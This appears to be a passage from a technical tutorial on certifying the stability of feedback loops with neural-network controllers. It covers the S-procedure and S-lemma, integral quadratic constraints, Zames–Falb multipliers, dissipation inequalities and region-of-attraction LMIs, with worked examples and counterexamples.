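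The three-neuron policy of the previous section gives a five-by-five matrix, with three unknowns in P and three multipliers. The policy's third neuron receives 2w_a − w_b, so it contributes the term 2λ_c(w_c − α_c(2w_a − w_b))(2w_a − w_b − w_c). This term doesn't contain the state x. It links the second layer to the first, and the terms of the first two neurons link the first layer to x.

### One multiplier per neuron

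Kamal and colleagues derive the same inequality for their wind-turbine policy. They introduce a diagonal matrix of multipliers, but then write the combined condition with a single λ in front of all the sector terms. This uses only the sum of the sector inequalities, so the test can fail even when separate multipliers would satisfy it.

Consider a loop with one state and two neurons,

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.4w₁ − 0.02w₂,

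where the first neuron's input is x, the second's is 20x, and both have the sector [0.6, 1]. If h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' gains, one step multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.4h₁ − 0.4h₂. This factor always lies between 0.4 and 0.72, so the loop is comfortably stable.

With V = x² and a single λ, the test fails. At x = 0, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, the change in V is 0.16 and the sector terms add up to −2λ, so λ would have to exceed 0.08. At x = 1, w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 16, the change in V is −0.686 and the sector terms add up to 32.08λ, so λ would have to be below about 0.021. The test succeeds with separate multipliers, such as λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.00125. Here λ₂ is 400 times smaller than λ₁ because the second neuron's values are 20 times as large and its sector term is quadratic in them.

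### Why P and λ can be found together

Each entry of the combined matrix is a sum of terms, each a known number times an entry of P or a λ. No entry of P is multiplied by a λ, so the condition is linear in P and λ jointly. It is therefore an LMI, which is convex, and a solver can search for P and λ at the same time.

Searching for P and λ together can prove stability for considerably larger errors than fixing P first. Stanford's lecture notes *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) contrast this joint search with the older habit of choosing P for the linear part of the loop alone and hoping that it also works for the nonlinear loop. For example, suppose that x⁺ = Mx + e, where M is the stable two-by-two matrix from the first section, with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), and we know only that the error e satisfies |e| ≤ γ|x|. Solving P − MᵀPM = I gives a Lyapunov function for the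 loop without the error, and that P proves stability for γ up to about 0.129. Searching for P and λ together raises the limit to 0.207. No method can raise it further, because an error of that size, e = Δx for some constant matrix Δ, moves an eigenvalue of the loop to 1.

The inequality is no longer linear if anything else is unknown. The sector slopes multiply the λ's, so one must fix the intervals before solving and try wider ones in separate runs. The network's weights multiply both P and the λ's, so, as Kamal and colleagues point out, the condition is nonconvex when the weights are unknown, as they are during training.

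### Why nothing is lost with one constraint

The S-procedure certified the true interval for the tanh loop, although replacing the original claim with a stronger condition could have made the certified interval smaller. This follows from the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let q₀ and q₁ be quadratic functions, with q₁(z) > 0 for at least one z. Then q₀ ≥ 0 wherever q₁ ≥ 0 if and only if some λ ≥ 0 makes q₀ − λq₁ nonnegative everywhere.

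When there is a single constraint and the claim is true, some multiplier proves it, so control theorists call the S-procedure "lossless" in this case. A stability proof needs the strict version, in which q₀ is positive at every nonzero z with q₁(z) ≥ 0 and the combination is positive definite. The Stanford notes state that the strict version also holds for quadratic forms under the same assumption.

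In the tanh loop, the test can therefore fail only if V fails to decrease at some nonzero pair (x, w) inside the sector. When α ≤ 0.25, w = αx gives such a pair, since the loop then multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.8α ≥ 1. The sector bound α is tight because tanh has gain α at the ends of the interval. With one state, every quadratic V is a multiple of x², so no other choice would do better. In larger loops, the sector or the choice of V usually makes the test conservative, even when the S-procedure is lossless.

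### A proof of the S-lemma

The one-line argument above proves one direction. For the other, Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006), in *On the S-procedure and some variants*, and Pólik and Terlaky give versions of Yakubovich's proof, which restates the problem in terms of a set of points in the plane. Let q₀ and q₁ be quadratic forms, without linear or constant terms. The general case reduces to this one by adding one coordinate. Let F be the set of points (q₁(z), q₀(z)) for all z.

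Lloyd Dines proved in 1941 that F is convex. Scaling z by t multiplies both coordinates by t², so F consists of entire rays from the origin. If z₁ and z₂ produce two points of F, then the image of z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ traces a path in F from the first point to the second as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees. Replacing z₂ with −z₂ gives another path between the same points, because a quadratic form has the same value at z₂ and −z₂. At least one of the two paths crosses every ray between the two points. Since F contains all of each ray crossed, it contains the line segment between the points.

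The rest is a separation argument. Suppose that q₀ ≥ 0 wherever q₁ ≥ 0. Then F contains no point with q₁ ≥ 0 and q₀ < 0, so it misses the lower right quadrant. Both sets are convex, and a straight line can therefore separate them. This means that there are numbers a and b, not both zero, with

a q₀(z) − b q₁(z) ≥ 0 for every z,

while a q₀ − b q₁ ≤ 0 throughout the quadrant. The point (0, −1) belongs to the quadrant, so a ≥ 0. Points (1, −δ) with δ as small as we like also belong to it, so b ≥ 0. If a were zero, b would be positive and q₁ could never exceed zero, which contradicts the assumption that q₁(z) > 0 for some z. So a is positive, and λ = b/a is the multiplier.

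The assumption about q₁ cannot be dropped. The lecture notes *Nonconvex QCQP, SDP relaxations, and S-lemma* give the example q₁ = −x² and q₀ = −x² + x. Here q₁ ≥ 0 only at x = 0, where q₀ = 0, so q₀ ≥ 0 wherever q₁ ≥ 0. But q₀ − λq₁ = (λ − 1)x² + x is negative just to the left of zero for every λ. A sector with α < β always satisfies the assumption, because q₁ > 0 at any point strictly between the two lines.

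### Two constraints can defeat the procedure

With two constraints, a true claim may have no multipliers that prove it. Pólik and Terlaky discuss the pair of forms x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and a counterexample is easy to build from them. Suppose we know that

q₁ = x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0 and q₂ = 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0.

The first inequality means that |x₁| ≥ |x₂|, and the second means that x₁ and x₂ don't have opposite signs. Together they imply that x₁x₂ ≥ x₂², and hence that

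q₀ = 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² ≥ 0.

The matrix of q₀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, −2), so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is −2. The matrices of q₁ and q₂ both have trace zero, so the matrix of q₀ − λ₁q₁ − λ₂q₂ has trace −2 whatever the multipliers are. A positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative trace, so no certificate exists. The constraints are strictly feasible, since q₁ and q₂ are both positive at (2, 1).

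If we rename x₁ as v and x₂ as w, q₀ becomes 2w(v − w), and requiring it to be nonnegative gives the sector condition for [0, 1]. The constraints then mean that the neuron's gain has magnitude at most 1 and is not negative. Together they are equivalent to the sector condition, but the S-procedure cannot derive the sector condition from them. It can derive each of them from the sector condition, because v² − w² − 2w(v − w) = (v − w)² and 2vw − 2w(v − w) = 2w² are never negative. Two descriptions of a neuron can therefore admit exactly the same pairs (v, w) and still give tests of different strength.

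### Where the loss comes from

A certificate always proves more than the pointwise implication we need. Suppose q₀ − λ₁q₁ − λ₂q₂ is nonnegative everywhere, with λ₁ and λ₂ nonnegative. Summing this inequality over any list of points shows that the total of q₀ is nonnegative whenever the totals of q₁ and q₂ are, even if individual points violate the constraints.

This stronger statement is false in the counterexample. At the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), q₁ equals 1 and −1, which sum to zero, and q₂ is zero at both. But q₀ is 0 at the first point and −2 at the second, so its total is −2. The second point violates q₁ ≥ 0, but the positive value of q₁ at the first point offsets this in the sum.

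With only one constraint, such compensation is harmless. The second proof of the S-lemma in Pólik and Terlaky's survey shows that we can always replace the list with one that has the same total for every quadratic form and whose points all satisfy the constraint. If q₀ has a negative total, at least one of the new points must then violate the original claim. In the example, replacing (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 makes q₁ zero at both points, but q₂ is then 1 at the first and −1 at the second, so the second point now violates the constraint on q₂.

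*A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* (De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty, 2021) gives the geometric version of this argument. The claim is true when the set of all points (q₁(z), …, qₘ(z), q₀(z)) misses the region where q₀ is negative and the other coordinates are not. If some z satisfies all the constraints strictly, then multipliers exist exactly when the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, also misses the region. For one constraint and quadratic forms, the set is already convex by Dines's theorem, so it equals its hull. In the counterexample, the set is the surface q₀ = q₁ + q₂ − √(q₁² + q₂²), which is a hollow cone. Its hull includes a point in the region, q₁ = q₂ = 0, q₀ = −1, halfway between the images of z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1).

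The S-procedure can be lossless even with several constraints. In the two-neuron loop above, λ₁ = 0.72 and λ₂ = 0.0018 prove that |x| shrinks by a factor of at least 0.72 at each step, which is exactly the worst case. For some families of problems, the procedure is always lossless. Pólik and Terlaky list the case in which all the matrices are diagonal and the case in which they are all combinations of two fixed matrices. Boris Polyak proved in 1998 that two constraints cause no loss in three or more variables if some combination of their matrices is positive definite. None of these results covers a general network with dozens of neurons. Researchers are still looking for wider conditions. For example, *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (Chancelier and De Lara, 2026) studies how small q₀ can become when the constraints have given values.

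For networks, then, a search may also fail because a suitable V exists but no multipliers can prove that it works. *Extension of S-procedure in the Analysis of Multivariable Control Systems* attributes overly conservative stability criteria to the fact that the S-procedure is not necessary when there are several constraints. Full-block multipliers, which also weight products involving two different neurons, can remove some of this conservatism.

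### From Lur'e to Yakubovich

According to Derinkuyu and Pınar, Lur'e and Postnikov used the procedure in 1944 without theoretical justification. Their positive results were still valid, because finding suitable multipliers is enough to prove the result. But nobody knew whether failing to find them implied anything about the system. Pólik and Terlaky trace the name to Aizerman and Gantmacher, who called it the "S-method" after an auxiliary matrix S, which stood for "stability".

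Some of the mathematics was already available outside control theory. In 1937 Paul Finsler proved a version of the S-lemma for equations. If xᵀAx > 0 at every nonzero x where xᵀBx = 0, then A + yB is positive definite for some real y. Dines proved his convexity theorem in 1941, and Yakubovich used it to prove the S-lemma in 1971.

Boyd and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s, Yakubovich, Popov, Kalman and others reduced the matrix inequalities of the Lur'e problem to tests that an engineer could apply by drawing a curve. The best known is the circle criterion. These tests handled plants with many state variables but didn't extend usefully to more than one nonlinearity. Pólik and Terlaky derive the matrix form of the circle criterion from the S-lemma in a few lines. For a continuous-time plant with one sector-bounded nonlinearity, the LMI has a solution if and only if some quadratic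 V proves stability for the entire sector. They also divide the LMI by its multiplier to eliminate it, since only the ratio of P to λ matters. With many neurons, this division eliminates only one multiplier.

Despite the two-constraint counterexample, the S-procedure can be lossless for any number of constraints. Megretsky and Treil proved this in 1993 for quadratic forms whose argument is a whole signal over infinite time instead of a vector at one instant. Their result assumes that delaying a signal leaves the value of every form unchanged and that some signal satisfies all the constraints strictly.

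## What do constraints that hold over time add to pointwise ones?

A sector condition constrains a neuron's input and output at a single instant, so it allows the neuron's gain to jump arbitrarily from one step to the next. For example, a neuron that receives the inputs 2, 1 and 0 at successive steps and produces the outputs 0, 1 and 0 satisfies the [0, 1] sector condition w(v − w) ≥ 0 at every step, where v is the input and w is the output. But tanh and ReLU never decrease, so neither could give a smaller output for 2 than for 1.

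An inequality that links successive steps excludes this sequence. If φ never decreases and φ(0) = 0, then at every step k

w(0)(v(0) − v(−1)) + w(1)(v(1) − v(0)) + … + w(k)(v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ 0,

where v(−1) = 0. To see why, let F(v) be the integral of φ from 0 to v, which is never negative. When the input moves from v(k−1) to v(k), F grows by at most w(k)(v(k) − v(k−1)), because φ never decreases. The sum is therefore at least F(v(k)). For the impossible sequence, the sum after two steps is 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1.

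### Two ways to write an IQC

This inequality is an integral quadratic constraint, or IQC. To build one in the time domain, we pass v and w through a stable linear filter Ψ, call its output z, and choose a symmetric matrix M. The constraint requires the sum of zᵀMz over time to be nonnegative. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. In the example, the filter stores the previous value of v, so z(k) = (v(k) − v(k−1), w(k)). If M has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), zᵀMz is twice the term in the sum above.

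Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, define IQCs by frequency instead. Let v̂(jω) and ŵ(jω) be the Fourier transforms of v and w, which describe how much of each signal is a sine wave of frequency ω. A component satisfies the IQC defined by the matrix function Π if

∫ (v̂, ŵ)* Π(jω) (v̂, ŵ) dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. The star means conjugate transpose, and the energy of a signal is the integral of its square. By Parseval's theorem, one can compute an energy from the signal or from its Fourier transform, so the two definitions agree when Π = Ψ*MΨ. The IQC literature calls Π a multiplier. Here "weight" means the number λ that multiplies a constraint in the S-procedure.

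Any pointwise constraint becomes an IQC when we sum it over time, because a sum of nonnegative terms is nonnegative. The filter then passes v and w through unchanged, and Π is the constant matrix M. For a sector, M is the matrix from the static quadratic constraint. In the literature on neural controllers, "IQC" often means this static case, so an analysis described as using IQCs does not necessarily use information that links different times.

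Summing the constraints over time weakens them, because a surplus at one step can offset a violation at another. This does not affect the LMI of the previous section, whose certificates already prove the claim for the summed constraints.

### The Megretski–Rantzer theorem

The theorem concerns a loop in which G is a stable linear system and Δ contains everything nonlinear or uncertain:

v = Gw + f, w = Δ(v) + e.

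The signals f and e are disturbances. The loop is stable if there is a constant C such that, for every time T, the energy of v and w up to T is at most C times the energy of f and e up to T. Megretski and Rantzer show that for a broad class of differential equations this is equivalent to exponential stability, so the state also converges once the disturbances stop.

The loop is stable if Δ is causal, has bounded gain, and meets three conditions:

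1. For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed, meaning that its equations have a unique solution that depends only on past and present disturbances.
2. For every τ between 0 and 1, τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π.
3. For some ε > 0 and every frequency ω, (G(jω), I)* Π(jω) (G(jω), I) ≤ −εI.

Condition 2 requires the IQC integral to be nonnegative for every pair of signals that Δ can produce, while condition 3 requires it to be negative for every nonzero pair that G can produce.

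We can apply the theorem to the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)), using discrete-time frequencies in place of continuous ones. The loop's linear part is unstable, so we first move a fixed gain from the neuron into the linear part. For |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x) = 0.881x + 0.119z with |z| ≤ |x|, and the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.495x(k) − 0.095z(k). The constraint |z| ≤ |x| corresponds to Π = diag(1, −1), and condition 3 then requires that G not amplify sine waves of any frequency. The largest amplification from z to x is about 0.19, so condition 3 holds by a wide margin. With this Π, the theorem reduces to the classical small-gain theorem.

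The change of variables also helps with condition 2. If the upper left block of Π is nonnegative and the lower right block is nonpositive, it is enough to check the IQC at τ = 1. The local sector [0.762, 1] does not have this property, because it excludes the zero function, which is τΔ at τ = 0.

Without condition 2, the test can certify an unstable loop as stable. In Part II of *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Rantzer and Megretski (1997) take G(s) = 2/(s + 1) and a Δ that passes its input through unchanged. The loop then obeys dv/dt = v, which grows exponentially. Their IQC requires the energy of v − Gw to be at least half the energy of w. Δ satisfies this IQC, and condition 3 holds. But condition 2 fails at τ = ½, where the loop obeys dv/dt = 0 and is on the border between stability and instability.

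### Why stability cannot be lost on the way

Without disturbances, no nonzero signal of finite energy can circulate in the loop, because the IQC integral would have to be both nonnegative and negative. But signals in an unstable loop can grow forever, which gives them infinite energy, so neither inequality applies to them. Megretski and Rantzer therefore start from a loop that is obviously stable and gradually increase the nonlinearity.

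The proof begins with a bound for signals of finite energy. Take any such v, let w = τΔ(v), and let r = v − Gw be the mismatch around the loop. The IQC integral is nonnegative for the pair (v, w) and at most −ε times the energy of w for the pair (Gw, w). These pairs differ only by r, so if r is small, their integrals are close, and w must be small too. Writing ‖v‖ for the square root of the energy of v, we get a constant c₀ with

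‖v‖ ≤ c₀‖v − τGΔ(v)‖.

The same c₀ works for every τ from 0 to 1.

If the loop is stable for some τ, increasing τ to τ + δ changes the signal that returns to v by δGΔ(v). The size of this change is at most δ‖G‖‖Δ‖‖v‖, where ‖G‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the largest factors by which G and Δ can amplify a signal. If c₀δ‖G‖‖Δ‖ is below 1, the bound still limits the size of v after this change, so the loop with τ + δ is also stable. Because the loop was stable at τ, this calculation holds up to every finite time T, so it also covers signals that might have grown forever.

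At τ = 0 the loop is open and is stable because G is stable. The allowed step size depends on c₀, ‖G‖ and ‖Δ‖ but not on τ, so the steps don't have to shrink as τ increases. For example, if c₀‖G‖‖Δ‖ = 5, steps of 0.19 are short enough, and six of them are enough to reach τ = 1.

### From frequencies to a matrix inequality

Condition 3 is an inequality that must hold at each of infinitely many frequencies. Checking it on a grid of frequencies could miss a narrow peak between two grid points. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1962, replaces all these inequalities with one LMI.

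Let the linear system be dx/dt = Ax + Bw with A stable, and let Q be a symmetric matrix. The quadratic form (x, w)*Q(x, w) is negative for every nonzero sinusoidal w and the sinusoidal x that it produces, with a uniform margin over all frequencies, if and only if there is a symmetric P for which the matrix with block rows

(AᵀP + PA, PB) and (BᵀP, 0),

plus Q, is negative definite. One direction is easy. The LMI implies that the rate of change of xᵀPx plus the quadratic form is negative. When x is a sine wave, xᵀPx returns to the same value after every period, so its average rate of change is zero and the average of the quadratic form must be negative. The substance of the lemma is the converse, that a suitable P always exists.

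As a check, we can find the values of γ for which the system dx/dt = −x + w always keeps the size of x below γ times the size of w. The squared gain for a sine wave of frequency ω is 1/(1 + ω²), which is largest at ω = 0, so the answer is γ > 1. In the LMI, Q = diag(1, −γ²), and the sum has rows (1 − 2p, p) and (p, −γ²). It is negative definite when p > ½ and γ² > p²/(2p − 1). The right side has its minimum of 1 at p = 1, so the LMI also gives γ > 1.

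To combine several IQCs, Megretski and Rantzer set Π = λ₁Π₁ + … + λₘΠₘ with nonnegative weights. Each Πᵢ contributes a known matrix Qᵢ, so the LMI contains λ₁Q₁ + … + λₘQₘ and is jointly linear in P and the weights. A solver can search for both at once, as in the previous section, but x now contains the filters' memory as well as the plant's state, so each filter makes P larger.

### Saturation with three descriptions

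Megretski and Rantzer's main example has the plant

P(s) = s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1)

and the controller w = sat(−ky), where y is the plant's output, k is a positive gain, and sat clips its input to the interval from −1 to 1. They ask how large k can be. (P(s) is the plant here, not the Lyapunov matrix.)

When the sector [0, 1] is the only constraint, condition 3 becomes Re P(jω) > −1/k at every frequency, which is the circle criterion. The real part of P(jω) is lowest near ω = 0.49, where it is about −0.123, so the criterion proves stability for gains up to about 8.12. The proof uses only the fact that the output of sat lies between zero and its input at every instant.

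The Popov criterion also uses the fact that sat is one fixed function of its current input. The integral of φ(v)·dv/dt then depends only on where v starts and ends, and it is zero if v starts and ends at zero. Since this is an equation, its weight η can have either sign. The test becomes

Re[(1 + jωη)P(jω)] > −1/k at every frequency,

and it succeeds for gains up to about 8.90. The improvement is small because one η has to serve all frequencies. Setting η to about −0.112 raises the lowest point near ω = 0.49, but it also pulls the expression down towards −0.112 at high frequencies. A more negative η would make those frequencies the bottleneck.

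The third description, due to Zames and Falb, uses the slope of sat, which is always 0 or 1. This description is enough to prove stability for every positive gain. Barabanov's theorem on the Kalman conjecture gives the same result, because the plant has three state variables and the loop is stable when any positive constant gain replaces the saturation.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives this description from the argument that opened this section. If φ never decreases, then for every time shift s

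∫ v(t) φ(v(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(t − s) φ(v(t)) dt.

In other words, the output of φ matches its own input better than it matches any shifted copy of the input. Now take a weighted average over all shifts, with weights h(s) ≥ 0 whose integral is at most 1. The right side still cannot exceed the left, so

∫ φ(v(t)) · (v(t) − ∫ h(s) v(t − s) ds) dt ≥ 0.

The Zames–Falb multiplier is the filter in the second factor, which subtracts the weighted average from v. Each admissible h gives a different IQC, so φ satisfies infinitely many of them. If φ is also odd, the integral of φ(v(t)) times a shifted input is at least minus the integral of φ(v(t)) times the unshifted input, so the weights h(s) may have any sign as long as the integral of |h| is at most 1.

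The argument fails for functions that are only known to lie in a sector. Let φ(1) = 1 and φ(2) = 0, which the sector [0, 1] allows, and let the input be 1 and then 2. Multiplying each output by its own input and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. Pairing each output with the next input instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, so the shifted copy gives a larger sum. An upper limit on the slope adds information. If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], v − φ(v) can replace v inside the second factor, which gives the IQC that Megretski and Rantzer use.

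For the saturation example, Megretski and Rantzer choose a filter that subtracts from v(t) an average of its future values, in which the value s seconds ahead has weight e⁻ˢ. The filter's frequency response has nonnegative real part at every ω, and so does its product with P(jω), so 1/k can be any positive number. Condition 3 is strict, so the weights have to be shrunk slightly. They use the version for odd functions, but these weights are all positive, so the proof covers any function with slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0.

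Turner credits R. O'Shea with introducing multipliers of this kind, and Zames and Falb with working out the precise mathematics. Turner adds that they are much harder to apply than the circle or Popov criterion, because the user must find a good h among infinitely many. In continuous time, the user can fix the poles of the filter in advance, bound the integral of |h| (sometimes very conservatively), or use filters that are not rational functions. Turner considers the best approach undecided.

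The search is simpler in discrete time, where h can be a finite list of numbers. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) requires these numbers to be nonnegative and to add up to at most 1. These constraints are linear, so they fit into an LMI. The simplest case, which the paper calls the off-by-one IQC, compares each step only with the previous one.

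IQCs can also describe components for which no useful pointwise inequality exists. The current input to a delay does not constrain its current output. But a short delay hardly changes a slow sine wave, and this can be written as an inequality at each frequency. Megretski and Rantzer add an uncertain delay to the saturation example. With the small-gain theorem, stability can be proved only for gains up to about 1.37, however short the delay is. They instead combine the Zames–Falb constraint with IQCs that use an upper limit on the delay, and calculate a maximum gain for each limit.

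### What a failed search means

Megretski and Rantzer state that if no nonnegative weights satisfy condition 3, some bounded operator satisfies all the IQCs and destabilises the loop. The theorem therefore certifies every loop whose stability follows from the listed IQCs, and in this sense it is not conservative.

The saturation example makes this concrete. At k = 10 the circle criterion fails. Replace the saturation by the linear filter

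Δ(s) = (0.959s + 0.043)/(s + 1.044).

At every frequency, the response of the filter Δ lies inside the circle in the complex plane with diameter from 0 to 1, so Δ satisfies the sector constraint integrated over time. At ω = 0.494, the linear part of the loop amplifies a sine wave 2.43 times and delays it by about 60 degrees, while Δ shrinks it by the same factor and advances it by the same angle, so the wave returns unchanged and the loop oscillates forever.

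Unlike the filter, saturation cannot advance the phase of a sine wave, because its output is a fixed function of the current input. The integrated sector constraint does not encode this property. The Zames–Falb constraint used above excludes the filter, which is why it can certify the loop at k = 10.

The claim of no conservatism holds only relative to the list of IQCs, because the destabilising operator need not be a neural network, or even a function without memory. Adding valid IQCs never makes the test more conservative, but even the full Zames–Falb family fails to certify some stable systems.

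A failed search can still point to a real instability. Lessard and colleagues apply IQCs to optimisation algorithms, treating the gradient of the function being minimised as the nonlinearity. For the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, their test failed once the ratio of the function's largest curvature to its smallest exceeded about 18. They then constructed a function with a ratio of 25 on which the method never finds the minimum.

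### Hard and soft IQCs

A hard IQC holds over every finite time horizon, whereas a soft one need hold only over infinite time. The inequality for nondecreasing functions at the start of this section is hard, because its running total is never negative. But the same constraint has another form, with terms v(k−1)(w(k−1) − w(k)). Over infinite time the two sums are equal. For a ReLU neuron with inputs 1, 3 and 0, their running totals are:

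| Step | Input and output | w(k)(v(k) − v(k−1)), running total | v(k−1)(w(k−1) − w(k)), running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The second form is soft, though it corresponds to the same Π. Seiler, Packard and Balas point out in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that whether an IQC is hard depends on how one factors Π into Ψ and M. At least for common choices of Π, the distinction between hard and soft matters only when the filter has memory. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that the soft and hard versions are equivalent when Π is constant and has a positive definite upper left block and a negative definite lower right block.

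Lyapunov proofs favour hard IQCs because they follow the state from the start to some finite time T. In discrete time, suppose that

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + λz(k)ᵀMz(k) ≤ 0

at every step. Adding these inequalities up to step T shows that V has risen by at most −λ times the running total of zᵀMz. If the IQC is hard, the running total is nonnegative and V cannot end above its starting value. If the IQC is soft, the total may be negative at T, and V may then be higher than at the start.

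Even with a hard IQC, V can rise at individual steps, because only the total has to be nonnegative. Lessard and colleagues therefore note that V is not strictly a Lyapunov function, although it serves the same purpose. They also define a stronger type of IQC, which weights step k by ρ⁻²ᵏ for some ρ below 1. With it, an LMI of the same kind proves that the state shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρᵏ. Every pointwise constraint is also an IQC of this stronger type, for any ρ.

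Soft IQCs can still be used in such proofs. In the ReLU example, the soft total is always v(k)w(k) below the hard one, so V minus a suitable multiple of that product cannot end above its starting value. The proof then works if this new quantity is still positive away from the equilibrium. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) uses a general version of this idea, a bound on how negative a soft IQC can become by a finite time. This bound makes soft IQCs usable when no hard factorisation exists, and it can reduce conservatism when one does.

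### The dissipation-inequality version

Seiler and colleagues use hard IQCs to prove a version of the theorem without scaling the nonlinearity. Their condition is that there are a positive semidefinite P and positive numbers λ and γ for which V, a quadratic function of the states of the plant and the filter, satisfies

dV/dt ≤ γ(|f|² + |e|²) − (|v|² + |w|²) − λzᵀMz

for all values of the signals. This is a dissipation inequality. It limits how fast V, which plays the role of stored energy, can grow. Integrate it from 0 to T, starting from rest. V ends at or above zero and the IQC term is nonnegative, so the energy of v and w up to T is at most γ times the energy of the disturbances.

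The proof requires the IQC and well-posedness only for Δ, not for every τΔ, and it doesn't require G to be stable. For stable G, the condition is equivalent to the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov LMI with the extra requirement that P be positive semidefinite.

A rational Π has a hard factorisation if its upper left block is positive definite and its lower right block is negative definite, with a uniform margin over frequency. The Popov IQC lacks this margin, but an arbitrarily small change is enough to create it. *Robust control synthesis for uncertain linear systems with input saturation* (2026) constructs hard factorisations for the part of a signal that saturation cuts off and uses them to design controllers.

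A hard factorisation alone does not guarantee a suitable P, because the proof also needs the opposite inequality, the one for G, to hold up to every finite time. Carrasco and Seiler (2017), in *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results*, show how this can fail even for a G that halves its input. They factor one Π in two ways and apply a sine wave that stops after ten seconds. In both cases the integral for G ends at −1.25, as it should. With the first factorisation, which is hard for Δ, the integral is positive for roughly the first 2.8 seconds, while with the second it is negative throughout. The second factorisation's filter Ψ is stable and has a stable inverse, and Carrasco and Seiler prove that this makes both inequalities hold up to every finite time.

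These results narrow the advantage of the original scaling argument. Older multiplier methods insert a filter and its inverse into the loop, so a filter that looks ahead in time, like the one in the saturation example, must first be split into causal parts. The IQC theorem does not need this step. But *Factorization of multipliers in passivity and IQC analysis* (Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon, 2012) shows that the split always exists for rational multipliers that have a positive real part at every frequency and are bounded along with their inverses. For such multipliers, both approaches prove the same loops stable.

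The dissipation version is useful for neural policies mainly because it tracks the state. The frequency-domain theorem relates disturbances to signals and usually assumes constraints that hold for all inputs, whereas a local sector holds only while the state stays in a certain region. Seiler and colleagues list loops that are only locally stable among the natural extensions of their version. *Robustness analysis of uncertain discrete-time systems with dissipation inequalities*, by Hu, Lacerda and Seiler, extends the approach to discrete time and to loops that start from a nonzero state, which is the case a region of attraction describes.

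## How is a region of guaranteed stability computed for a trained network?

The LMI for a whole network proves that V decreases as long as every neuron's input stays in its interval. A guarantee for a trained policy also requires a set of starting states from which those inputs never leave their intervals. Yin and colleagues computed such a set in 2020 by adding a second LMI, and later papers that certify neural controllers with quadratic constraints often build on their result.

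### Two matrix inequalities

The method takes a linear plant, a trained policy with fixed weights, and an equilibrium x*. For each first-layer neuron i, the user picks a half-width δᵢ, which allows the neuron's input to range over v*ᵢ ± δᵢ. Interval propagation then gives every neuron in the network a local sector. The candidate region is the ellipsoid

E = {x : (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ 1}.

The same P defines V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), so E is the set where V ≤ 1. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues assumes that a positive definite P and nonnegative multipliers λ satisfy two conditions:

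1. R₁ᵀQ(P)R₁ + R₂ᵀS(λ)R₂ is negative definite.
2. For every first-layer neuron i, the matrix with rows (δᵢ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P) is positive semidefinite, where Wᵢ is row i of the first weight matrix W₁.

Then x* is asymptotically stable, and E lies inside its region of attraction.

Condition 1 is the LMI derived earlier from the S-procedure, with x and w now measured from the equilibrium. Its first term is the change in V over one step, and its second is the weighted sum of the sector terms.

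Condition 2 requires E to fit between the two parallel planes where neuron i's input reaches the ends of its interval. The largest value of Wᵢ(x − x*) over the ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, so we need WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δᵢ². This inequality is not linear in P because it contains P⁻¹. A standard identity, the Schur complement, turns it into the matrix inequality in condition 2, which is linear in P. For example, if Wᵢ = (1, 0) and P = diag(p₁, p₂), the condition reduces to δᵢ²p₁ ≥ 1. The ellipse extends 1/√p₁ from its centre along the first axis, so the condition means that this distance is at most δᵢ.

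Condition 1 restricts only the shape of the ellipsoid, because multiplying P and all the λ's by the same positive number leaves it satisfied. Condition 2 limits the ellipsoid's size. For a plant with two states and a policy with two layers of 32 neurons, condition 1 involves one 66 × 66 matrix and condition 2 involves 32 matrices of size 3 × 3. If the policy receives only a measurement Cx rather than the full state, W₁C replaces W₁.

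### Why the proof is not circular

If the state x(k) is in E at some step k, the sectors hold at that step, so V decreases from step k to step k+1 and x(k+1) is also in E. This reasoning is not circular, because the sectors at step k depend on x(k) being in E, while the conclusion is about x(k+1).

- By condition 2, every first-layer input at step k is in its interval. Interval propagation then puts every deeper input in its interval too, so all the sector inequalities hold at step k.
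- By condition 1, V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) − ε|x(k) − x*|² for some fixed ε > 0.
- V(x(k)) is at most 1, so V(x(k+1)) is at most 1 as well, and x(k+1) is in E.

The step from k to k+1 uses the sectors only at step k, without assuming anything about where x(k+1) is. The argument is therefore ordinary induction, starting from a state we choose inside E. Because the state is in E at every step, the inequality in the second point also holds at every step. Summing these inequalities, as in the first section, proves convergence.

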